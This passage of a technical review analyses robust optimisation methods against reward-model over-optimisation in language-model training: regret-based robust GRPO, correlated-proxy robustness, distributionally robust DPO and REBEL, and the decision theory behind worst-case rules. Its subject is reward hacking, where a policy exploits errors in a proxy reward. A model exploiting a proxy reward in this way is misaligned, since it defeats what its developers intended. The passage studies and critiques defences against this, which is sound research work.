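The implementation builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more probable and limits the size of each update. The robust version adds the bonus before this normalisation. It rescales the answers' probabilities to sum to one within the group, giving shares $\tilde\pi_k$, and uses a correspondingly smaller radius $\tilde\delta$. The bonus for answer $k$ is

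$$\tilde\delta\, G\, w_k\,\tilde\pi_k, \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\exp\big((\hat r_k - \tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k)/\tau\big),$$

with weights $w_k$ that sum to one. The factor $1/\tilde\pi_k$ corrects for the fact that the model samples probable answers more often. All this takes very little computing time, because the model already produces the probabilities when it writes the answers.

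If all 16 answers in a group are equally probable, the bonuses sum to $\tilde\delta$, as they should. But the sum can be much smaller when the probabilities differ. For example, if 16 answers have equal scores, with $\tilde\delta = 40$ and $\tau = 2$, but one has a share of one in a million and the others share the rest equally, the bonuses sum to about 0.003 instead of 40. Long answers to the same prompt often differ in probability by much more than a factor of a million, since small differences multiply over a hundred tokens. So either the code keeps the probabilities closer together than the printed formulas do, or the bonus was often negligible.

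The paper also tests a "hard" version, which gives the whole bonus to the sampled answer with the highest $\hat r_k - \tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k$. This version has the opposite weakness, because if scores within a group differ by only a few points, a bonus of 40 outweighs those differences. After normalisation, the chosen answer has an advantage of nearly 3.9 and each of the other fifteen has about −0.26, almost regardless of their scores.

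### A radius that grows as the model drifts

A reward model is likely to be least accurate far from the answers it learned from, so Wang and colleagues let the radius grow during training. They motivate this with an inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Let $h(y)$ be the absolute error in the score of answer $y$, and let $\pi_0$ be the initial model. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

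The last term depends only on the initial model, so it stays fixed during training. The KL divergence is the part that changes, and the algorithm can estimate it from sampled answers. This suggests the rule

$$\tilde\delta = \tilde\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The divergence affects only the radius here. The training objective contains no penalty on it.

The inequality doesn't prove that the resulting ball contains the true reward. Its left side weights each error by the answer's current probability, whereas the $\ell_1$ radius limits the unweighted total. The fixed term is also unknown because it depends on the errors.

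To choose $\tilde\delta_0$, the paper proposes a pilot study in which the proxy and a stronger reward model both score answers from the initial model. Their total disagreement serves as a first guess. According to the appendix, the actual runs used a simpler radius, equal to $\alpha$ times the divergence averaged over the last 20 updates. This has no base term, so the radius starts at zero. With the reported $\alpha = 10$, it would be roughly 300 at the divergence where the method did best, compared with 40 in the fixed-radius runs.

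### The experiment

The language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has about half a billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with 512 held out for testing. The model generated 16 answers of at most 128 tokens for each prompt, and each run consisted of 300 updates. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters. A larger reward model served as the judge and never supplied the training signal. The table gives the highest gain over the initial model on the judge's scale, from runs with five random seeds.

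| Method | Peak gain on the judge | Gain on the proxy at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smoothed bonus, growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Five reward models, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
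| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Value robustness | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group. BSPO discourages answers unlike those in the training data, and InfoRM penalises answers using an auxiliary model of the information in the reward. BSPO, InfoRM and the two ensembles of five reward models are meant to prevent over-optimisation, but all four did worse here than GRPO without any protection.

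Value robustness came last, which fits the argument that it is too conservative when the scores are informative. But the gap between 0.79 and 1.43 overstates the effect of switching from value to regret, because the best regret method also used smoothing and a growing radius, while the value-robust runs used a fixed one. The hard version of the regret method, at 1.17, is a closer comparison. It clearly beat value robustness but fell short of GRPO, so the best method's advantage over ordinary training came from the refinements and not from regret alone.

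Wang and colleagues' main proxy agreed with the judge on 85.7% of pairs. They repeated the comparison with two other proxies. The methods' results were similar with the proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, as one would expect when there is little error to guard against. With the proxy that agreed on 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

### How much the result can bear

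There is fairly good evidence that regret beats value robustness in this setting, but much weaker evidence that it beats ordinary training.

The lead over GRPO is 0.16, and the table of peaks gives no spread across the five seeds. Each peak is the highest of 61 evaluations during training, so the optimizer's curse applies to the table too. Choosing the peak afterwards gives every method perfect early stopping, although someone without access to the judge wouldn't know when to stop. It also hides how badly each method does if training continues.

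The judge also labelled the 20,000 pairs of answers used to fine-tune the main proxy, so the proxy's errors are those of a smaller model imitating the judge. A proxy may differ from people's values in quite different ways. The procedure in the paper tunes $\alpha$ and $\tau$ on the judge's scores, but a developer who had a stronger reward model could simply train on it. The search covered 20 combinations of the two settings for the winning method, and the appendix describes no comparable search for the baselines. The chosen $\alpha$ was the largest value tried, so the best value may be higher.

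None of the methods compared used a KL penalty, the usual safeguard. Wang and colleagues point out that some recent large-scale training also omits it, but GRPO with a tuned penalty would have been the natural comparison. The test was also very small by the standards of 2026, using a model with half a billion parameters and short answers, and no person rated any of the answers.

### Guarantees from coverage

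Wang and colleagues prove the earlier bounds on how far each criterion can fall short for many prompts at once, using the $\ell_1$ cost weighted by coverage. Let $\mu_x(y)$ be the share of the reward model's training data for prompt $x$ that consists of answer $y$, and assume every answer has some share. The weighted error, averaged over prompts, is at most $\varepsilon$. Only policies within a fixed distance of the initial model are allowed. The dual norm of a policy, or of a difference between two policies, is then

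$$C(v) = \max_{x,\,y}\frac{|v(y\mid x)|}{\mu_x(y)}.$$

The norm uses the maximum over prompts rather than the average because $\varepsilon$ limits only the average error. If all the error falls on 1% of prompts, the error on those prompts can be $100\varepsilon$.

Let $\pi^\circ$ be the best allowed policy under the true reward. As before, the value-robust bound is $2\varepsilon\, C(\pi^\circ)$, and the regret bound is $2\varepsilon$ times the largest $C(\beta - \pi^\circ)$ over the policies $\beta$ that could be best.

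Suppose one prompt has four possible answers with coverage $(0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$. The initial model gives them probabilities $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$, and training may move at most 0.1 of the probability. Every allowed policy gives the second answer at least 0.3, so $C(\pi^\circ)$ is at least $0.3/0.05 = 6$. Two allowed policies differ by at most 0.2 on any answer, so $C(\beta-\pi^\circ)$ is at most 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the value-robust bound is at least 6 and the regret bound is at most 4. The regret bound is smaller because the probability that all allowed policies share cancels, as in the earlier example.

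These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method does better. The regret bound can also be the larger of the two, because two policies may put weight on different poorly covered answers. The algorithm doesn't enforce the limit on distance that the bounds assume. For real language models, $C$ can be enormous, since the data contain almost none of the possible answers to any prompt.

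### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) maximise worst-case value over a different set of rewards. They build on work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the initial model. The set contains every reward that has correlation $c$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy.

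Rescale the proxy to $\tilde r$, with mean zero and variance one under the reference policy $\pi_0$, and do the same with the true reward. Any reward in the set is then $c\,\tilde r$ plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the uncorrelated part, and the worst-case value is

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

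The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average, under $\pi_0$, of $(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2$. ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalises the square root of the whole divergence. The new formula first subtracts the part of the drift that follows the proxy, because the adversary can't penalise that part.

In the running example, let the reference policy give equal weight to all four options, so that the estimates have mean 6 and standard deviation 3.39. The mixture $(0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0)$ departs from equal weights exactly in proportion to the estimates, so its second term is zero. It is the best choice for every positive correlation up to about 0.85. If the true values have the same mean and standard deviation as the estimates, it guarantees 7.61 at a correlation of 0.7, compared with 6.97 for the even split between the first two options and 5.73 for the first option alone. Unlike with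 an $\ell_1$ ball, the recommendation depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy never gives some answer, this set places no limit on that answer's value and the worst case is unboundedly bad, whereas a Wasserstein ball of finite radius always keeps the worst case finite.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments. In the language-model environment, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and a model with 8 billion supplied the true reward. The worst-case value was −0.10 for their method and −1.84 for ORPO, in units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. But their method raised the true reward by only 0.35 points, compared with 0.54 for ORPO and 0.15 for an ensemble of reward models. In a traffic simulation, their method again had a far better worst case and a lower true reward than ORPO.

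A method that optimises a worst case should do well on that worst case, so the reduction in true reward is the more informative result. That comparison is not quite even, because ORPO's settings were chosen with knowledge of the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose $c$ by searching for the value with the best worst case, and they say that no principled way to choose it exists yet. A user therefore faces much the same difficulty as in choosing a radius.

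### Uncertainty about the preference data

Other methods put the ball around the distribution of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Each data point consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer people preferred. Training minimises the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein or KL ball around the distribution of these points.

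A ball around the distribution of recorded comparisons suits a developer who trusts the labels but expects different users or prompts after release, while a ball around the scores suits one who doubts the scores themselves. If every annotator prefers longer answers whatever their quality, a KL ball doesn't reveal the problem, because it can only reweight the recorded comparisons. A Wasserstein ball can also move them, so the choice of ground cost matters again. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a transport cost between texts may not reflect what people regard as similar. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) include a badly specified ground cost among the choices that can make transport methods fail.

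Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the same idea to REBEL, an algorithm that fits changes in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward between two answers. The loss isn't linear in the data, so the dual-norm formula for a linear objective doesn't apply. For order 2 and a small radius $\varepsilon$, they approximate the worst-case loss by

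$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i) + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|_2^2}.$$

The second term penalises a model whose loss would change sharply if the data changed slightly. The loss can't be differentiated with respect to raw text, so each data point needs a numerical representation, and the distance between representations becomes the ground cost.

Under assumptions that include linear rewards and good coverage, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the policy's $d$ parameters shrinks like $d/n$ with $n$ data points, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs for robust DPO gave $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a hundred data points per parameter, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, before constants. Sahu and Wells measure the error against the robust policy they would get if they knew the full data distribution, so their result is about how much data the method needs and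 doesn't show that robustness helps users.

In one experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a reward that weighted an anger score at 10% and a fear score at 90%, then varied the weights at test time. The methods without robustness lost reward steadily as the weights moved away from their training values. Robust DPO did modestly better, and robust REBEL better still. In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters was trained on some quality scores and tested on others, and the robust versions again did better. Both experiments changed the preferences in the way these methods are designed to handle, and they used only 64 and 128 test prompts. In the first, the most stable method used a $\chi^2$ ball, not a Wasserstein one.

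## Deciding whether this model of ambiguity fits the problem

The $\chi^2$ ball that gave the most stable results in the GPT-2 experiment is one of many alternatives to a Wasserstein ball. When the objective is linear, these sets are easy to compare, because any two that allow the same average objective vectors give every mixture the same worst-case value, even if they contain very different distributions.

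### What other ambiguity sets protect against

The table gives the worst-case values of the first option alone and of an even split between the first two options. Under "One estimate", the centre is a point mass at $(10, 8, 5, 1)$. Under "Two assessors", the centre gives probability one half each to that vector and to $(8, 10, 5, 1)$. The sizes of the sets are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

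| Ambiguity set | One estimate: first alone | One estimate: even split | Two assessors: first alone | Two assessors: even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, radius 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 8.56 | 9 |
| Box: each scenario's probability within 0.2 of the centre's | 10 | 9 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Mixture set: any weighting of the scenarios | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Moment set with a known mean | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
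| Total variation ball, radius 0.1, no negative values | 9 | 8.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Moment set: each mean within 4 of its estimate | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wasserstein ball, $\ell_1$ cost, radius 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

KL balls, probability boxes and mixture sets only reweight scenarios the decision-maker has already listed. A single estimate leaves nothing to reweight, so the first option keeps its full value of 10. With two assessors, these sets lead to the even split, which is worth 9 in both scenarios and so guarantees 9 however large the set is. But that guarantee fails if the assessors share a mistake. For example, the split is worth 6 if both overrate the first two options by 3. Reweighting suits someone who has the right list of scenarios and is unsure only how often each occurs.

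A moment set contains all distributions that meet given conditions on their averages, such as a known mean and covariance matrix. For a linear objective, knowing the mean removes all the ambiguity. But a newsvendor's profit can vary a lot between distributions with the same mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues warn that moment sets always include some implausible distributions, which a decision-maker with ample data could rule out.

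If the mean is uncertain, the shape of the set of its possible values matters, as it does for a Wasserstein ball. Separate intervals for each option's mean never justify mixing options. In 2010, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed an ellipsoid around the estimated mean. For a linear objective, this ellipsoid gives the same penalty as a Wasserstein ball with a covariance-scaled transport cost, so there is no need to choose between the two models.

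A total variation ball limits how much probability can move but not how far. Without a lower limit on values, every mixture has a worst case of $-\infty$ at any positive radius. In the table, the adversary moves a tenth of the probability to a vector of zeros. When the ball is centered on a single estimate, this lowers every mixture's value by 10%, so there is no reason to hedge.

With a single estimate, only the Wasserstein ball leads to the split. It does so because the $\ell_1$ cost allows one estimate to be badly wrong but not all of them at once. Under the $\ell_\infty$ cost, a Wasserstein ball of radius 4 gives the same figures as the separate intervals.

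### A comparison on pension data

Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi (2026), in *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, tested the three sets on a pension fund modelled on the Canada Pension Plan. The fund chooses contributions and investments, and aims to keep its funding ratio (assets divided by the present value of liabilities) at 1.05 or more. The scenarios cover four market conditions, from steady growth to volatile decline. The mixture set combines four lists of probabilities for these conditions, and the box set lets each probability vary around a central value. The Wasserstein ball also lets the returns themselves change. The test used 1,000 simulated return scenarios and eleven decision dates.

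| Model | Average funding ratio | Average return per period | Contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball | 1.048 | 1.85% | 6.1% |
| Box | 1.011 | 1.40% | 6.4% |
| Mixture set | 0.967 | 0.35% | 5.4% |
| One assumed distribution | 0.866 | 0.06% | 3.4% |

(The paper prints the mixture fund's average ratio as 0.976, but its eleven figures average 0.967.)

The Wasserstein fund performed best, although even its average fell just short of the target. Its contribution rate is nearly twice that of the fund with one assumed distribution, so part of its lead over that fund may come from collecting more money. Higher contributions can't explain its lead over the box fund, which collected slightly more than the Wasserstein fund did.

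The sizes of the sets are a bigger problem. Ghahtarani and colleagues set the Wasserstein radius by multiplying a range of probabilities by an average return, and nothing makes that radius comparable to the width of the box. One of the four printed lists of probabilities sums to 0.86, which would distort the mixture model if the calculations used it. The significance tests treat eleven consecutive dates as independent observations. The study is therefore a reasonable argument for some robustness in this fund, but weak evidence that Wasserstein balls beat the other sets.

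### Penalties on a policy as protection against reward errors

Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a penalty from the expected reward to keep a policy random or close to a reference policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that using any convex penalty of this kind is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem in which an adversary chooses the reward function. The adversary may choose any function, but its departures from the estimated reward are penalised by an amount that depends on the policy penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised objective also maximises the expected value of the adversary's chosen reward, with no penalty subtracted.

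Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which errors a KL penalty protects against. For a single decision, the penalised problem is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_n}\ \langle \pi,\hat r\rangle - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which estimate $i$ is too high. The penalty equals the largest loss $\langle\pi,d\rangle$ over the set

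$$\Big\{d : \sum_i \pi_{0,i}\,e^{d_i/\tau} \le 1\Big\}.$$

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality from the previous section shows that no error in this set causes a loss greater than the penalty. The error $d_i = \tau\log(\pi_i/\pi_{0,i})$ causes a loss equal to the penalty.

In the running example with a KL penalty, equal reference weights and $\tau = 2$, the best mixture is about $(0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01)$, with a guarantee of 7.99. The worst error lowers the first value by 2.01 and the second by 0.01, and raises the third by 2.99 and the fourth by 6.99, which makes all four options worth 7.99. Under this penalty, every option with some reference weight keeps some weight. With a norm ball, the adversary only lowers the values above the common level, and the options below it get no weight.

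The set also differs from a norm ball by excluding every error that makes the estimated value of the reference policy too high, since Jensen's inequality gives $\sum_i\pi_{0,i}d_i \le 0$ for every error in the set. At every strength $\tau$, this rules out one estimate being too high while the others are exact. If the first estimate is 4 too high and the rest are right, the mixture above is worth 6.41, well below its guarantee. A KL penalty therefore suits someone who trusts the reference policy's average score but doubts the differences between options. An $\ell_1$ ball better suits someone who fears one bad estimate.

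When the reference weights are equal, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength gives the same mixture, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. But that constant changes the ambiguity set, which now contains only errors that make every estimate too low. The "guarantee" therefore rises to 10.76, more than any option's estimated value. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this explains a puzzling earlier result, in which stronger regularisation seemed to make policies less robust.

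Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, deriving a penalty from a set of errors. A norm ball of reward errors in each state gives a norm penalty on the policy, as in the dual-norm formula. They also recover the KL penalty (at strength 1) from a set in which estimate $i$ is too high by at most $\log(\pi_i/\pi_{0,i})$. These limits depend on the policy, so they are hard to interpret as beliefs about the world.

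So different sets can lead to the same penalty, and different criteria can lead to the same policy. Derman and colleagues also discuss the negative Tsallis entropy, $\tfrac12(\|\pi\|_2^2-1)$, as a penalty. In the running example, using this penalty at strength 4 gives the mixture $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)$, and so does minimising worst-case regret under the $\ell_1$ cost at radius 4. We therefore can't tell from a developer's penalty alone which errors they had in mind.

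### The axioms behind the worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maxmin expected utility says what someone must accept in order to choose by worst cases. It concerns preferences between acts, where an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. There are six axioms:

- The person can compare any two acts, and their preferences are transitive.
- Preferences are continuous, so no act is infinitely better than another.
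- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- Mixing two acts with the same *constant* act, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers. (A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.)
- If the person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

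Preferences satisfy all six axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The preferences determine the set uniquely.

The last axiom is the preference for hedging. With the two assessors and an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 4, the first and second options each guarantee 5, and an even split between them guarantees 7. Mixing an option with a constant provides no hedge, so half on the first option and half on a certain 5 still guarantees 5. Ordinary expected utility extends the fifth axiom to mixtures with any act, so hedging has no value of its own under it.

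The axioms support the worst-case form but do not determine which distributions belong in the set. A decision-maker who accepts all six still has to justify a transport distance, a ground cost and a radius. The hedging axiom also comes close to assuming what is in dispute, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that hedging is reasonable.

Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which the amygdala was more active when people faced unknown probabilities, and one in which rhesus macaques avoided ambiguous gambles for juice. These findings help explain why the worst-case rule appeals to people, but they don't settle whether to use it, because a widespread aversion can still be a mistake.

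### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian who is unsure which distribution is right gives each one a probability and averages them into a single distribution. A risk-neutral Bayesian therefore never needs to randomize between decisions, just as a risk-neutral person who knows the distribution doesn't.

In the earlier example with possible vectors $(6, 8, 5, 1)$ and $(10, 4, 5, 1)$, the even split between the first two options guarantees 7. If both vectors are equally probable, the first option is worth 8 on average and the split only 7, so hedging lowers the average by 1. The split is optimal for a Bayesian only if $(6, 8, 5, 1)$ has probability exactly 0.75, in which case the first two options and every split between them are worth 7 on average.

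A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the decision-maker has no grounds for saying whether that probability is above or below 0.75. This reply is fair when there is no record of similar estimates, or when a search process picks out options *because* their scores are too high. It is much weaker when past errors give even a rough idea of the probabilities. Choosing the radius also takes judgement, and someone who can defend a radius of 4 over a radius of 1 usually knows something about how probable large errors are.

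A risk-averse Bayesian may still split money between options to reduce the spread of outcomes, but that argument has nothing to do with ambiguity.

### Positions in between

Economists have developed models that care about ambiguity without looking only at the worst case. In the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), the decision-maker gives each distribution $P_k$ a probability $p_k$, as a Bayesian does, but maximises

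$$\sum_k p_k\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\langle\pi,r\rangle]\big)$$

with a concave function $\phi$. If $\phi$ is linear, this is the Bayesian rule. As $\phi$ becomes more sharply curved, the result approaches the worst case over all distributions with positive probability.

Let $\phi(v) = -e^{-av}$, and let the two vectors above be equally probable. The best weight on the first option is then $0.5 + \log(3)/(8a)$, or 1 if that is smaller. This weight is 1 up to $a \approx 0.27$, 0.77 at $a = 0.5$, and 0.64 at $a = 1$. As $a$ grows, the weights approach the even split. The model uses everything the decision-maker knows about probabilities, but it needs more than a radius as input.

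Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini (2006) proposed variational preferences, which replace the hard boundary of the ambiguity set with a cost $c(P)$:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_n}\ \min_P\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\langle\pi,r\rangle] + c(P)\big\}.$$

The worst-case rule is the special case in which $c$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside. A natural alternative is to charge for transport, with $c(P) = \lambda W_2(P,P_0)^2$. This is the duality formula from earlier with a fixed price and no budget. Under the $\ell_1$ ground cost, the adversary's best move gives the penalty

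$$\frac{(\max_i\pi_i)^2}{4\lambda}.$$

In the running example, all the weight goes to the first option if $\lambda$ is at least $1/4$. Between $1/4$ and $1/8$, the first option gets $4\lambda$ and the second gets the rest. From $1/8$ down to $1/32$, the even split is best. With the $\ell_1$ ball, the best choice jumps from the first option alone to the even split at radius 2, while the penalized version moves between them gradually. The gradual change is an advantage for a decision-maker who is unsure about the radius.

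### Whether a lottery is a hedge

Someone who draws one option at random carries out only that option. In the running example at radius 4 under $\ell_1$, an even draw between the first two options guarantees 7 only if the worst case can't respond to the draw. If it can, each option faces its own worst case, and the lottery is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac12\cdot 4 = 5.$$

This is less than the 6 that the first option guarantees alone. A lottery's guarantee is a weighted average of the options' separate guarantees, so in this case no lottery can beat the best single option.

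In most problems the facts don't depend on how a coin lands, which favours the answer of 7. Howard Raiffa used this point in 1961 to argue against the usual reading of Ellsberg's urns. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. But the lottery benefits only people who can commit to its result. If the coin picks the second option, someone who still applies the worst-case rule is guaranteed only 4, and would rather switch to the first option for 6 or toss again for 7.

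The hedging axiom doesn't resolve this. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, the lottery takes place after the state of the world is settled. Applying the axiom to a coin tossed beforehand means also assuming that the order doesn't matter, but here the lottery can be worth 7 or 5 depending on the order.

Dividing resources avoids the problem. If the true values are $(10, 4, 5, 1)$, an investor who splits money evenly between the first two options receives 7, while someone who picks one of them at random receives 10 or 4. The investor also doesn't have to commit to anything, because they hold both options throughout.

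Choosing repeatedly is close to dividing between the options. Over 100 independent draws with the same values, the average result has a standard deviation of 0.3 around 7, and strict alternation gives exactly 7. A language model that answers the same prompt for many users is in a similar position. But if the decision-maker sees the results as they arrive, they will soon learn that the second option is worth only 4. They should then stop choosing it, and a model that picks one mixture permanently no longer fits the problem.

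### Signs of a poor fit

A choice that changes a lot within the range of radii the decision-maker considers reasonable is a warning sign. Suppose they would accept anything from 1.5 to 2.5 in the running example. Under the $\ell_1$ cost, the first option alone is optimal for some radii in that range and the even split for others, so the model doesn't settle which to choose. Each choice falls 0.25 short of the best guarantee at one end of the range. The mixture $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)$ is never more than 0.125 short, so it is a sensible compromise if the decision-maker can divide the weight freely. If they can't, they should try to learn more about the top two options before relying on the rule. A choice that changes when someone lists an option twice points instead to a badly chosen ground cost.

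Another check is to write out the worst case and judge whether it is believable. Under $\ell_1$, the error to look at is the one that brings the top options to a common level. At radius 4 it leaves $(7, 7, 5, 1)$, so the first estimate would be 3 too high and the second 1 too high, which is easy to imagine. At radius 25 it leaves all four options worth $-0.25$, so the first estimate would be 10.25 too high.

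If the decision-maker is sure that at least one option is worth having, they should exclude the possibility that none is, by adding lower limits to the values, changing the ground cost or reducing the radius. This raises the best available guarantee and may change the mixture. If equal division was the answer only because that possibility was included, it gave up estimated value to protect against an error the decision-maker considers impossible.
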